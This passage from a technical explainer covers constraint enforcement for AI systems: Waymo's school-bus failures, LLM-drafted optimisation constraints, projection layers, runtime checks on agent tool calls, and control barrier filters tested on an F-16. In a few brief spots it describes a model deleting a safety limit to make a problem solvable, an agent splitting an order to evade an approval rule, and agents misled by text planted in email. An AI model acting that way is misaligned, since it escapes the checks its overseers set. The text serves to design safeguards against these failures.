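for some very small $\varepsilon$. The assistant's answer then counts as evidence instead of settling the matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car's own sensors put the probability of an active signal at 90%, and that assistants answer correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the probability is still

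$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 8\%.$$

That is far too high for driving past children. The limit on position is still a hard constraint, and the probability applies only to the car's information. The remedy works only if the car's probabilities are accurate, which must be tested separately.

### The record since the recall

Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November 2025, before it filed the recall. Austin ISD, the city's school district, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year in its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Five came after Waymo sent a letter on 5 November offering reassurance about its software updates, and in one of those five a student was still in the road. Some of these cars may not yet have had the new software, but that cannot explain the incident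 in January.

By late January the district had documented 23 incidents, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Waymo had also met Austin officials in December to review data on different light patterns and conditions (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). This suggests that part of the problem was recognising the signals, which changing priorities alone would not solve.

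On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

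Waymo also maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer pointed out that none of the incidents had led to a collision, and that human drivers in Austin had once committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. A fair comparison would need the number of buses each group encountered. Still, the claim may well be true, since five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were ordinary passenger vehicles. But the rule applies to every pass, so a company can still break it even if its cars are safer than the average driver.

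### Letting a language model write the constraints

Language models can draft constraints from a written requirement and leave the calculation to an optimiser, as in the earlier inventory study. But if the model mistranslates the requirement, the optimiser will solve the wrong problem.

The correct answer to the two-supplier problem in the first section costs 240 dollars. If the language model leaves out the cheap supplier's limit of 30 units, the solver assigns all 50 units to that supplier and reports an optimal cost of 200 dollars, so the mistake looks like a saving. If the language model leaves out the storage limit instead, the solver still returns 240 dollars, because 50 units fit anyway. That error stays hidden until a week when the warehouse needs more than 80 units.

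Comparing a draft translation's final cost with the correct cost is therefore a weak test. A better test is to give the draft some orders it should accept and some it should reject, such as the earlier order of 30 cheap units and 60 expensive ones.

When the draft contradicts itself, a solver can supply more useful information. Suppose the requirements now include a limit on the expensive supplier:

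$$x_1 + x_2 \ge 50, \qquad x_1 \le 30, \qquad x_2 \le 15.$$

The last two constraints allow at most 45 units, so no order satisfies all three. If we remove any one of the three, a feasible order exists. A set of constraints with both properties is called an *irreducible infeasible subset* (IIS).

A simple way to find an IIS in an infeasible problem is to remove each constraint in turn and check whether the rest is still infeasible. If it is, the constraint stays out; otherwise, it goes back in. In this example, the storage limit of 80 stays out and the three constraints above go back in. In a problem with thousands of constraints, this can narrow the search for a mistake to a handful of constraints. A large problem may contain several IISs, so repairing one may not make it feasible.

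A program can send these three constraints back to the language model with the original text and ask it to look for a translation error, such as writing 15 where the text has 50. But if all three are correct, the requirements themselves conflict, and the IIS does not show which one to relax. A model told only to make the problem solvable could do so by deleting a safety limit. The designer can prevent this by locking the safety limits and requiring a person to approve any change the model proposes to them. In the meantime, the planner can treat the need for 50 units as a soft constraint and accept a shortage of 5.

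### How a specification fails

Even a consistent specification can be wrong, and a later proof will not repair it, because the proof covers only the formula as written.

The list of harms may be incomplete. For example, a school-bus formula that covers only the side with the stop arm leaves out students on the kerb side, where the Atlanta car drove past them. An incident or near miss in which the log records every constraint as satisfied is a sign that the list omits a harm.

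A measured quantity can also fail to track the harm it stands for. The school-bus software had a perfect collision record throughout. Citations track the harm more closely, but they depend on someone recording the violation and reporting it to the police. The absence of citations since March therefore doesn't prove that there were no violations. An independent count, such as a review of bus-camera video, can show whether a low citation count reflects better driving or less reporting.

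If two hard limits conflict, the solver reports infeasibility. If software settles the conflict through priorities or weights, one rule overrides the other in some situations, and there may be no error message. Waymo identified this problem after noticing that its cars were passing school buses more often. Engineers can look for such conflicts earlier by simulating situations in which two rules require different actions.

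Finally, the system may be unable to measure a quantity when it needs it. The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) that Waymo filed another recall in November 2026 after a collision in which a car had followed a traffic officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A rule about obeying an officer must specify what the car should assume when it cannot see one. Delay causes a similar problem, since a car at 35 miles an hour travels about 31 metres in the two seconds it might wait for an answer. These failures appear as a difference between the value the system used and the value reviewers later read from the video, so the log must record the value used and when the information arrived.

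## Enforcing constraints on a single decision

A constraint limits an AI system only if software applies it to each decision before the decision takes effect. Dai and colleagues use the term *propose-then-certify* for the guardrail described earlier, in which a learned model proposes a decision and a separate program checks it. The program, often an optimisation solver, can accept, repair, replace or refuse the proposal.

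The program should accept a proposal that meets every constraint and, where cost matters, is provably close to the cheapest option. Repair suits numerical decisions that miss a limit slightly, because running a generator at 60 megawatts (MW) instead of 61, for example, has nearly the same effect. If the proposal is far outside the limits, it is probably based on an error about the situation, and repairing it may not remove that error. The program should instead use a decision from a solver or a simple rule. Refusal works when doing nothing is safe for a while. A warehouse can usually wait an hour for a corrected order, but a power grid has to meet demand immediately.

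Dai and colleagues want every repair logged and repeated repairs treated as a warning, which can be a reason to narrow the permitted actions or bring in a person. Otherwise a failing model can go unnoticed, because every decision still satisfies the constraints after repair. A useful log entry contains the proposal, the final decision, the constraint that forced the change and the input data.

### Two generators

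Suppose two generators have to supply exactly 100 MW. Generator 1 can produce at most 60 MW and generator 2 at most 70 MW:

$$p_1 + p_2 = 100, \qquad 0 \le p_1 \le 60, \qquad 0 \le p_2 \le 70.$$

A learned model proposes (75, 35), which breaks the first cap and produces 10 MW too much. Two obvious repairs fail:

| Repair | Result | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cut each output to its cap | (60, 35) | 5 MW short |
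| Then share the missing 5 MW equally | (62.5, 37.5) | Generator 1 is over its cap |
| Project onto all the constraints together | (60, 40) | None |

*Projection* finds the feasible plan that minimizes $(p_1-75)^2 + (p_2-35)^2$. Because $p_2 = 100 - p_1$, the second cap requires $p_1$ to be at least 30, so feasible plans have $p_1$ between 30 and 60. The nearest balanced plan without the caps would be (70, 30), but 70 is outside this range, so projection gives (60, 40).

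The nearest feasible plan may not be the cheapest. If an hour of output costs 50 dollars per MW from generator 1 and 20 dollars from generator 2, then (60, 40) costs 3,800 dollars, while the cheapest feasible plan, (30, 70), costs 2,900. Projection stays as close to the proposal as possible, so it makes sense when the proposal reflects something the solver's objective leaves out. If the objective is complete and the solver is fast enough, the solver should minimise cost directly, and the learned model adds little.

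### Building the constraints into a neural network

Engineers can also make the repair the last layer of the network and train the network with it in place. *DiffSlack* (Wang, Fang and Zhang, 2026) points out that a filter added after training can create a mismatch between what the network was trained to output and what the system does. With a built-in layer, the training loss is computed on the corrected decision.

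Several kinds of layer exist. Most need a *convex* feasible set, which means that any mixture of two permitted decisions is also permitted.

| Layer | Constraints | Guarantee | Work per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form projection | Affine (bounds on weighted sums), no more sums than outputs | Exact, apart from rounding | One formula |
| Iterative projection | Convex | Equalities exact, inequalities to a tolerance | Many short steps |
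| Iterative linearisation | Smooth nonlinear | To a tolerance, under extra assumptions | Many longer steps |
| Radial or gauge map | Convex, with a known interior point | Exact, apart from rounding | One formula or a one-dimensional search |
| Differentiable optimisation layer | Convex | To the solver's tolerance | A full solver run |

#### Closed-form projection

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, correct the raw output $y$ with a single formula:

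$$P(y) = y + A^{+}\big[\max(b^l - Ay,\,0) - \max(Ay - b^u,\,0)\big], \qquad A^{+} = A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1}.$$

Each row of $A$ contains the weights of one constraint, and $b^l$ and $b^u$ are the lower and upper bounds. The square bracket measures how far each constraint is from being satisfied, and $A^{+}$ converts those amounts into changes in the output. The rows must be independent, so there can't be more rows than outputs. The generator problem has three rows (the balance and two caps) but only two outputs, so we first substitute $p_2 = 100 - p_1$, which leaves one output and one row, $30 \le p_1 \le 60$. The formula then lowers $p_1$ from 75 to 60.

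HardNet's formula leaves the value of every satisfied constraint unchanged, so its output is not always the feasible plan nearest to the proposal. For a proposal of (55, 55), it keeps $p_1$ at 55 and returns (55, 45), while the nearest feasible plan is (50, 50).

Min and Azizan tested HardNet on optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities. It showed no violations at the reported precision of one decimal place. Its average objective value was −14.10, against −14.28 for a conventional optimiser (lower is better), a gap of about 1.3%. It took 6.7 milliseconds, compared with 1,182 for the optimiser. A plain network scored −27.43, but only by violating all 50 equalities. Training took about 17 times as long with HardNet as without it.

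#### Iterative projection

When no formula exists, a layer can alternate between constraint sets that are easy to handle separately. In the generator example, it could cut the outputs to their caps, share the shortfall equally, and repeat. Generator 1's output is then 62.5 MW, 61.25 MW, 60.625 MW and so on, with the excess over its cap halving each round. After the first round, 12 more bring the excess below 0.001 MW.

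*Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) uses a related procedure, the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, which also keeps pulling the result towards the original proposal so that it converges to the nearest feasible point. If the algorithm stops early, the equalities still hold but some inequalities may be slightly violated. In a power grid, for example, the power would still balance exactly, but a generator might run slightly above its cap.

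In a small control problem with 1,000 test cases, PiNet met every constraint to within 0.001, with an average objective value about 0.02% above the optimum. Grontas and colleagues compared it with cvxpylayers, a differentiable optimisation layer, on problems with 100 variables. Both were about 0.35% from the optimum on average. For a batch of 1,024 problems, PiNet took 0.0135 seconds on a graphics processor, and cvxpylayers, which only runs on ordinary processors, took 2.59 seconds. PiNet took 0.096 seconds on an ordinary processor, so its better algorithm accounts for a factor of about 27 and the hardware for the rest.

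#### Nonlinear constraints

An obstacle makes the feasible set non-convex because a vehicle can pass it on the left or the right, but the average of those two paths goes through it. In *HardNet++*, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) replace each curved constraint with a linear approximation at the current point, take a damped step towards satisfying it, and repeat. They prove that the violations shrink towards zero if a solution exists, the constraints are smooth enough, and the violation never flattens out at an infeasible point.

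Their test was to steer a simulated vehicle around an obstacle from 100 starting positions. They compared HardNet++, at 500 steps per decision, with DC3, an older layer that reduces violations by gradient steps, and with a network trained on penalties alone:

| Method | Average extra cost | Worst extra cost | Worst error in the motion equations | Worst breach of the obstacle limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
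| HardNet++ | 1.4% | 18% | 0.058 | 0.006 |
| DC3 | 14% | 122% | 0 | 0.066 |
| Penalties only | 25% | 123% | 0.209 | 0.045 |

HardNet++ is clearly the best on cost and obstacle avoidance. But its error in the motion equations averaged 0.0013, and its worst error was over 40 times that. A system that needs a tolerance of 0.01 would have to check each output and reject some of them.

DiffSlack handles nonlinear limits by rewriting each inequality $g(p) \le 0$ as an equality, $g(p) + s^2 = 0$, and having the network predict the margin $s$ together with the decision. An iterative procedure then corrects the network's proposal, and good predictions of the margins start the correction closer to a feasible point. Wang and colleagues used DiffSlack to plan vehicle paths under 200 nonlinear constraints, and drove some of the paths with a real vehicle. The procedure is guaranteed to converge only if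 the proposal starts close enough to a solution, and it stops after a set number of steps even if it has not succeeded.

#### Radial maps, gauge maps and solver layers

A radial map uses an *anchor*, a point well inside the feasible set. If a proposal lies outside the set, the layer moves it in a straight line towards the anchor until it reaches the boundary. With a gauge map, the network produces numbers between −1 and 1, and the map stretches that range to fill the feasible set. For the generators, we could set $p_1 = 45 + 15z$ and $p_2 = 55 - 15z$, so that every $z$ from −1 to 1 gives a feasible plan.

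Both maps are fast, but they need to be given an anchor. When demand rises to 120 MW, $p_1$ must be between 50 and 60, so the old anchor of 45 is no longer feasible. Min and Azizan note that RAYEN, a well-known radial method, only handles constraints that stay the same for every input.

Differentiable optimisation layers run a solver inside the network and calculate how the solver's answer changes with the network's output. OptNet does this for quadratic programs and cvxpylayers for a wider range of convex problems. They are the slowest option, as the comparison with PiNet shows, but the solver can minimise actual cost instead of distance.

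### Learned models for power dispatch

Grid planners solve the generator problem for thousands of machines, and some studies require solving it tens or hundreds of thousands of times. A learned model can answer in milliseconds. *Optimization Learning* (2025) describes a network that first keeps each generator within its limits. Two repair layers then restore the balance and the required reserves, in that order, and they always find a feasible plan if one exists.

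The balance repair changes outputs in proportion to the available room. In our example, the plan (60, 35) is 5 MW short. Generator 1 has no room and generator 2 has 35 MW, so the repair adds one-seventh of each generator's room to its output, giving (60, 40). No generator can exceed its cap this way as long as the caps add up to at least the demand.

Feasible plans can still be expensive. Earlier studies found dispatch models with average gaps below 1% and worst cases above 100%. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, therefore train a second network whose output gives a lower bound on the cost. Suppose it predicts a power price of 49 dollars per MW. Every feasible plan adds up to 100 MW, so its cost is

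$$50p_1 + 20p_2 = 49 \times 100 + p_1 - 29p_2 \;\ge\; 4{,}900 - 29 \times 70 = 2{,}870.$$

No feasible plan can cost less than 2,870 dollars. The repaired plan (60, 40) costs 32% more than this bound, so with a tolerance of 2% the system discards it and calls a conventional solver. It would accept (30.5, 69.5), which costs 2,915 dollars, or 1.6% above the bound. A poor price prediction weakens the bound but never makes it false. A price of 40, for instance, gives a bound of 2,600 dollars. At worst, a bad second network sends too many cases to the solver.

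On a model of the European transmission grid, Klamkin and colleagues report speedups of up to 925 times with a guaranteed gap below 1%, and of over 1,000 times with a gap of 2%. A speedup of 925 implies that at most about one case in a thousand went to the solver, if those cases took a typical time to solve. The speedups apply to large batches as a whole, and the few difficult cases are solved no faster than before.

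The guarantee also depends on which constraints the dispatch problem treats as hard. Klamkin and colleagues treat the balance and the generator limits as hard, but they let power lines exceed their limits at a penalty of 150,000 per unit. If a plan costs 10 million (an invented figure), a 1% gap is 100,000, so a plan could be within that gap and still overload a line by two-thirds of a unit. An operator who needs hard line limits would have to check them separately.

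*Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) applies a closed-form repair to solar units on local networks. On a network with 33 connection points, the repair reduced optimality by 0.059% and was 28 times as fast as using a solver to find the nearest feasible plan.

### Whole-number decisions

Real generators often can't run below a minimum output. Suppose generator 1 must be either off or between 40 and 60 MW. We add a variable $u$ that is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off:

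$$40u \le p_1 \le 60u, \qquad u \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The plan (30, 70) is now impossible. But a solver that allows fractional values of $u$ can set $u = 0.6$ and still return that plan. Rounding $u$ down switches generator 1 off and leaves the grid 30 MW short. Rounding $u$ up requires at least 40 MW from generator 1, so generator 2 has to drop to 60. The best plan is (40, 60), which costs 3,200 dollars.

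The convex layers above can't enforce this rule because the permitted outputs have a gap between 0 and 40. With 50 generators there are also about $10^{15}$ on-off patterns, too many to try one by one. Dai and colleagues therefore use the learned model to generate a plan and a mixed-integer solver to enforce the whole-number rules just before execution. If the solver must stop early, it can return the best feasible plan found so far, usually with a bound on how much cheaper another plan could be.

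### Checking an agent's tool calls

A software agent acts through *tool calls*, structured requests that another program carries out, such as "order 60 units from supplier B". A checking program can intercept each call and test it against machine-readable rules. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes several such systems. In one of them, AgentSpec, each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement action. *Agentao* (2026) allows each call, denies it or asks for confirmation.

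Suppose the warehouse agent has spent 49,800 dollars of its 50,000-dollar daily cap and requests 60 units at 6 dollars each. The check works like this:

1. The program holds the call before it reaches the supplier.
2. It looks up the price, the stock and the day's spending in the firm's own records.
3. It calculates that the order would bring spending to 50,160 dollars.
4. It blocks the call, records the reason and returns it to the agent.

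The program should usually refuse the order and give a reason rather than cut it to 33 units to fit under the cap. If it cuts the order, the agent might plan the next day as if 60 units were on their way. Many calls also have no sensible repair. For example, if an agent tries to email a confidential file to the wrong person, sending it to the "nearest" permitted recipient would be no better.

The second step matters most, because an agent can be wrong about prices or stock, and text planted in an email can mislead it. The gates in *NOMOS* (2026) use only facts from tool results and from what the user has said, never statements generated by the model. They run within microseconds and don't call a language model. *ActGov* (2026) does use a language model, but only to fill in specific fields, such as where an argument came from, before fixed rules determine the decision. The language model can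 misclassify the source, so the result is less certain than a check on spending.

Some limits depend on earlier calls. If orders above 10,000 dollars need approval, an agent can avoid the rule by splitting a 15,000-dollar order in two. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes permitted sequences of calls, and a new call runs only if the history plus that call is the beginning of a permitted sequence. Simultaneous calls can also break a limit. If 200 dollars remain, two orders of 150 dollars would each fit, so the program has to reserve the money when it approves the first one.

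*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested small hand-written checks on tool arguments and database records. The benchmark's tools carry out forbidden changes, and the score depends on the final state of the database. A single forbidden change can make a task impossible to finish correctly, so blocking these changes could increase the number of tasks completed. Safety checks therefore do not always make a system less useful. The benefit would probably be smaller where the tools already reject invalid requests.

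People have to write and maintain such checks. NOMOS compiles them from written policies instead, which brings back the earlier problem of mistranslated rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the value of formal checks depends as much on what the log records as on what the rule language can express. For example, a rule against sending payments to account numbers taken from emails cannot be checked if the log does not record where each number came from.

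### How enforcement fails

#### No feasible decision

HardNet, PiNet and DiffSlack all assume that a feasible decision exists. If demand rises to 140 MW, there isn't one, because the two generators' caps add up to 130 MW. After the substitution $p_2 = 140 - p_1$, HardNet's row has a lower bound of 70 and an upper bound of 60. For a proposal of 65, the formula adds 5 and subtracts 5, so it returns 65. Generator 2 then has to produce 75 MW. Both generators exceed their caps, and the formula gives no error message.

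The system therefore has to test for feasibility before it projects and check the result afterwards. Dai and colleagues treat infeasibility as a signal to escalate. For a grid, the response must be ready in advance, such as an agreed list of customers to disconnect until demand falls by 10 MW.

#### A missed deadline

An iterative layer that stops early may return (60.625, 39.375), which is balanced but exceeds the 60 MW cap. If an anchor is available, a final radial step fixes this with very little extra computation. Moving towards the anchor (45, 55) until the cap holds gives (60, 40). The layer can also run its iterations with a slightly lower cap, such as 59.9 MW, so that a small remaining error doesn't push the output over the real cap.

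A solver that produces no answer at all is harder to deal with, because the previous plan may not fit the new demand. The system then needs a simple rule that is certain to finish in time, such as the proportional repair. A fast average speed is not enough, because Klamkin and colleagues' system is slowest when the learned model has done badly.

#### Distorted training gradients

A network learns from the *gradient*, which shows how the loss would change if the network's output changed slightly. *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* (Attari, Fan and Royset, 2026) shows that, for equality constraints, a projection layer multiplies the gradient by $I - A^{+}A$, which removes every component that would change the constrained sum. With generator costs of 50 and 20, this turns the gradient (50, 20) into (15, −15). The projected gradient is still useful because the network can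 learn from it to shift production from generator 1 to generator 2.

At the proposal (75, 35) the cap also binds. Any slightly different proposal still projects to (60, 40), so the gradient is zero, and the network gets no signal that another plan would save 900 dollars. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, show that both nearest-point projection and ordinary radial maps have this problem. Their alternative pulls every proposal some way towards the anchor, so that different proposals always give different decisions. One version for the generators is

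$$p_1 = 45 + \frac{1+d^2}{2+d^2}\,(c - 45),$$

where $c$ is the proposed output of generator 1 after clipping to the range from 30 to 60, and $d$ is the distance of the original proposal from 45 in tens of MW. A proposal of 75 becomes 58.6 and one of 65 becomes 57.5, so the gradient survives.

The layer never quite reaches the boundary, where the cheapest plan often lies. Even a proposal of 0 becomes 30.7, which costs about 2,920 dollars instead of the 2,900 at the boundary. The layer also changes proposals that were already feasible, turning 50 into 47.8, so it has to be part of the network during training and would make a poor filter for a finished model.

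#### A model that leans on the repair

When training scores only the repaired decision, (75, 35) and (90, 20) are equally good, because both become (60, 40). Nothing in that score keeps the network's raw outputs near the feasible set, so they can drift, and the size of the repair stops being a useful warning. A repair rate that climbs from 1% to 20% suggests that something has changed in a model trained without the layer, but 20% may be normal from the first day for a model trained with it. The alarm threshold therefore has to come from that model's own test record.

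Designers can add a small penalty to the training loss for the distance between the proposal and its repair. This pulls (75, 35) back towards (60, 40), as far as the edge of the region where the cost gradient is zero, and ordinary variation during training may then move it out of that region. Designers can also run the model in simulation with the repair switched off, to see how much of its good behaviour comes from the repair layer. If most of it does, the layer's code and input data need the strictest testing, because a wrong capacity figure would pass straight into the final decision.

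## Keeping a system within its limits over time

Checking each decision by itself is not enough for a moving car, because a command can satisfy every limit now and still make a later collision unavoidable. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared, and has an obstacle 40 metres ahead. To stop, it needs

$$\frac{20^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 33.3 \text{ metres}.$$

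If the car keeps its speed for half a second, it will be 30 metres from the obstacle, too close for even full braking to prevent a crash. At that point it will not yet have broken a rule against touching the obstacle.

The *state* of a system is the set of quantities that determine what can happen next, here distance and speed. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses the standard name *backward reachable tube* for the set of states from which failure is inevitable under any policy. A safe system has to stay out of this whole set, which includes more than the collisions themselves.

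### Invariant sets

Let $x(t)$ be the state at time $t$ and $S$ a set of states. $S$ is *forward invariant* under a given controller if a system that starts in $S$ never leaves it:

$$x(0) \in S \;\Longrightarrow\; x(t) \in S \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0.$$

Being in $S$ is then an *invariant*, a condition that holds at every moment of operation.

A set of states $S$ is *control invariant* if some controller can keep the system in $S$ without exceeding the limits on its commands. For a controller that acts in discrete steps, this means that every state in $S$ has at least one permitted command that keeps the system in $S$ at the next step.

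The states in which the car's distance from the obstacle is at least its stopping distance form a control invariant set, because full braking always keeps the car within that set. The set of all states in which the car has not yet reached the obstacle is not control invariant, because it includes being 30 metres away at 20 metres per second, which is too close to stop in time.

### A barrier function for braking

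A *control barrier function* is a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative on a safe set and that engineers use to choose commands that keep the state in that set. For a car at distance $d$ and speed $v$, with braking limit $b$, a suitable choice is

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

This is the room that would remain after a full stop, here $40 - 33.3 = 6.7$ metres. If $u$ is the braking applied, the distance shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed falls at rate $u$, so

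$$\dot h = -v + \frac{v}{b}\,u.$$

Full braking keeps the margin constant. Without braking, the car loses 20 metres of margin per second.

The *barrier condition* limits how quickly the margin may shrink:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

When $h$ reaches zero, the margin may not shrink any further, so the car can't leave the safe set. Substituting $\dot h$ and solving for $u$ gives the required braking:

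$$u \ge b\left(1 - \frac{\alpha h}{v}\right).$$

The designer chooses $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the car must brake by at least 4 metres per second squared, while with $\alpha = 3$ it does not have to brake yet. The table shows the required braking at 20 metres per second for several distances.

| Distance | Margin $h$ | Braking with $\alpha = 1$ | Braking with $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
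| 60 m | 26.7 m | 0 | 0 |
| 50 m | 16.7 m | 1.0 | 0 |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | 4.0 | 0 |
| 36 m | 2.7 m | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 33.3 m | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

*When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) describes larger values as less restrictive but more myopic. Both values keep the car safe if the model is right.

The proof relies on the braking limit in the model. If the road is wet and the true limit is 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop, and the proof no longer guarantees safety. With $\alpha = 1$, the car brakes as hard as it can from the start and still hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second. With $\alpha = 3$, it starts braking later and hits the obstacle at about 10 metres per second.

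If a designer assumed a limit of 4 at all times, then with $\alpha = 1$ the car would start braking 70 metres from the obstacle instead of 53, even on a dry road. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) adapts the barrier condition to changing command limits and noise, and applies this to cruise control. The car must still detect that the road is wet before it needs the extra distance.

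### The nearest safe command

A *safety filter* is a module that passes a controller's command through when it is safe and changes it when it is not. Many times a second, a filter based on a barrier function does the following:

1. It reads the state and the proposed command.
2. It calculates $h$ and turns the barrier condition into a linear constraint on the command.
3. It finds the permitted command nearest to the proposal.
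4. It sends that command to the machine.

The third step is a *quadratic program*, so called because it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints:

$$\min_{u \in U}\; \|u - u_{\text{proposed}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x).$$

$U$ is the set of commands the machine can carry out. This is the projection from the previous section, except that the feasible set now changes with the state. For the car at 40 metres and $\alpha = 1$, the filter raises a proposal of 1 metre per second squared to 4 and passes a proposal of 5 unchanged.

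Such a filter can be very fast. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues ran one on an electric motor drive that needs a new command every 150 microseconds, and the slowest calculation took 28 microseconds. They avoided the difficult search for $h$ by building it from a known convex control invariant set. Their $h$ is 1 at a reference point inside the set and falls to 0 at the boundary. At each step, the filter must preserve at least a share $1-s$ of the current margin. With $s = 1$, it only stops the system from leaving the set. With smaller values, it intervenes earlier and more gently.

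### When no permitted command is safe enough

The braking example works because $h$ contains the braking limit. Designers often start from the distance alone, but braking affects the speed first and the distance only later. A *high-order* barrier function therefore applies the barrier condition twice. The first application limits the speed to $\alpha d$, and the second limits how quickly the car may approach that speed limit. If both use the same $\alpha$, the required braking is

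$$u \ge 2\alpha v - \alpha^2 d.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a car at 20 metres per second and 20 metres from the obstacle is inside the supposedly safe set. But the formula requires braking at 20 metres per second squared, more than three times what the brakes can deliver, so the quadratic program has no solution and the car will crash.

A smaller $\alpha$ fixes this. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the required braking never exceeds $0.3v$, which is 6 at a speed of 20. But at that speed the car must stay at least 67 metres from the obstacle, twice its stopping distance. For linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) shows how to choose such values so that the program stays solvable throughout a chosen region.

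Two safety conditions can also conflict, for example when an obstacle ahead requires braking of at least 4 but a truck close behind allows at most 3. If a separate filter enforces each condition, the last one to act overrides the other. Xu, Grizzle and colleagues (2016) put both driving functions into one quadratic program in *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control*. They designed the barrier functions to work together and tested the combined controller in a vehicle simulator.

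Engineers can at least detect when no command is safe. For a single command, such as braking, this happens when the largest lower bound exceeds the smallest upper bound. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) extends this test to several commands and to disturbances. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) also determines whether the cause is weak actuators or conflicting constraints. More power does not always help. For example, a stronger engine does not let a car move sideways.

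### Backup manoeuvres

It is often easier to find one manoeuvre that ends safely than a function $h$ that is valid everywhere. Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, describe filters that work this way:

1. The designer chooses a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, and a small set of states in which it keeps the system safe indefinitely, such as standing still short of the obstacle.
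2. At each step, the filter simulates the manoeuvre from the current state.
3. If the simulated path respects every limit and ends in the small set, the current state is safe.
4. The filter changes the proposed command as far as necessary to keep this true.

For the car at 40 metres, the simulation ends after 3.3 seconds with 6.7 metres to spare, the same margin as before. If the filter simulated only 2 seconds, the car would still be moving at 8 metres per second, and the filter would wrongly classify the state as unsafe.

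The fourth step can again use a quadratic program, with a constraint for each of many points along the simulated path. These constraints require calculating how the path would change if the starting state changed. With $n$ state variables, the filter has to solve $n + n^2$ differential equations, or 72 for an aircraft model with eight variables.

*Blending* needs only the $n$ equations of the simulation itself:

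$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{proposed}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(h_I,\,0)}.$$

Here $h_I$ is the smallest margin along the simulated path, including the margin for ending in the small safe set. The parameter $\beta$ sets how early the backup begins to take over. Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the proposal passes almost unchanged, but $\lambda$ reaches 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the backup has full control.

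Van Wijk and colleagues compared these methods on a simulated version of the braking problem, in which the main controller always accelerates towards a forbidden zone. The blended controller oscillated at the boundary because the two commands opposed each other, while the quadratic program avoided this oscillation. Their own method, which calculates the smallest share of the backup command that satisfies the barrier conditions, matched the quadratic program with much less computation.

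### Flight tests on an F-16

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a blended filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet. To their knowledge, no controller based on barrier functions had flown on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft before. They ran 14 scenarios in five flights with the US Air Force Test Pilot School in September 2024. An AI system can also fly the VISTA, but in these tests the filter supervised a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits.

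The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. The limits covered altitude, the force on the pilot in multiples of gravity (g), and a *geofence*, the boundary of the permitted airspace.

| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The measured force exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
| 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then to descend through the floor | The aircraft stayed within the limits but oscillated mildly near them |
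| Geofence | Flew at the fence, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft stayed inside, with the filter in almost complete control |
| Fence, floor and g-limits together | Tried repeatedly to break them over 10 minutes | The fence and floor held, with slight g overshoots |

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 scenarios as successes, including those with small breaches of the g-limit. The filter enforced that limit by capping the command at 4 g, which would have been enough if the aircraft had responded as their simple model predicted, with a delay but no overshoot. They suggest either adding a safety margin to the command or using a more complete model.

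The model also treats the aircraft as a point and leaves out wind. The filter intervened fairly far above the altitude floor, which restricted the pilot more than necessary. A stronger backup would reduce the oscillations but give the pilot less control near the limits.

In one scenario, the filter banked the jet to 75 degrees to keep it parallel to the fence. A level turn at that angle requires $1/\cos 75^\circ$, or about 3.9 g, which is just under the g-limit. With a steeper bank, the jet could not have held its altitude within that limit. This shows why a designer should choose a single backup manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft within all its limits at once.

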